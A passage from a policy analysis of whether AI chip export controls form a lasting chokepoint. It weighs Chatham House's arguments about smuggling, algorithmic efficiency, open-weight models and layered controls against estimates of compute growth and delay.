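Leading developers are also building larger clusters, which raises the compute a rival needs to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. A country that cannot increase the number of chips it buys or makes each year falls further behind in total compute, even as its models get cheaper to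 train.

### Are chips a permanent chokepoint?

Chatham House argued in April 2026 that it is outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. One reason it gave was smuggling. Another was that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them, as DeepSeek did. The third was that countries compete to get AI into wide use as well as to build the best model, which makes small models for particular jobs more valuable.

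The best reply is that better algorithms make compute more useful without replacing it. Pilz and colleagues describe this as the performance effect. When DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute, American companies with far more chips can use it too. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, those companies may gain more from it than DeepSeek. Even Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to compute, which DeepSeek's founder complained about in 2024.

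Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and it can make up the difference only through better algorithms. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the developer reaches that capability about two years late. The delay is one year if the requirement falls tenfold a year, and five years if it falls 1.57-fold. Such a delay would be worth having for a government that expects the next few years to be decisive, even though the chokepoint is temporary.

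The best Chinese open-weight models of 2026 weaken this reply, because they are months rather than years behind the leaders. Smuggled and rented chips probably explain part of why the gap is so small, and copying from the leaders explains more. A calculation based on chips alone therefore overstates how long controls can keep a particular capability from a rival.

The point about wide use is weaker than it looks, because millions of people using AI all day still need a great many chips, even though small models reduce the compute needed for each task. If the contest is about putting AI to work across an economy, as Chatham House thinks, a shortage of chips should matter more, at least until cheap local models can handle most tasks.

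Chips look like a fairly durable chokepoint for controlling how much AI a country can run in total and who first reaches the most advanced capabilities. They are a poor one for keeping an existing capability away from everyone else, because that requires every developer with a comparable model to keep its weights private.

Chatham House suggests adding three layers of control: compute thresholds that restrict the training of powerful models, limits on what queries people can run and at what scale, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. It argues that getting round all three is much harder than getting round one. That is true of closed models, which run on their owners' computers. But query limits and cloud customer checks don't apply to someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own machine, and a compute threshold at today's legal levels would have missed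 Kimi K2.5. For many capabilities, these layers would keep unauthorised users out only for the few months before a comparable open model appears.
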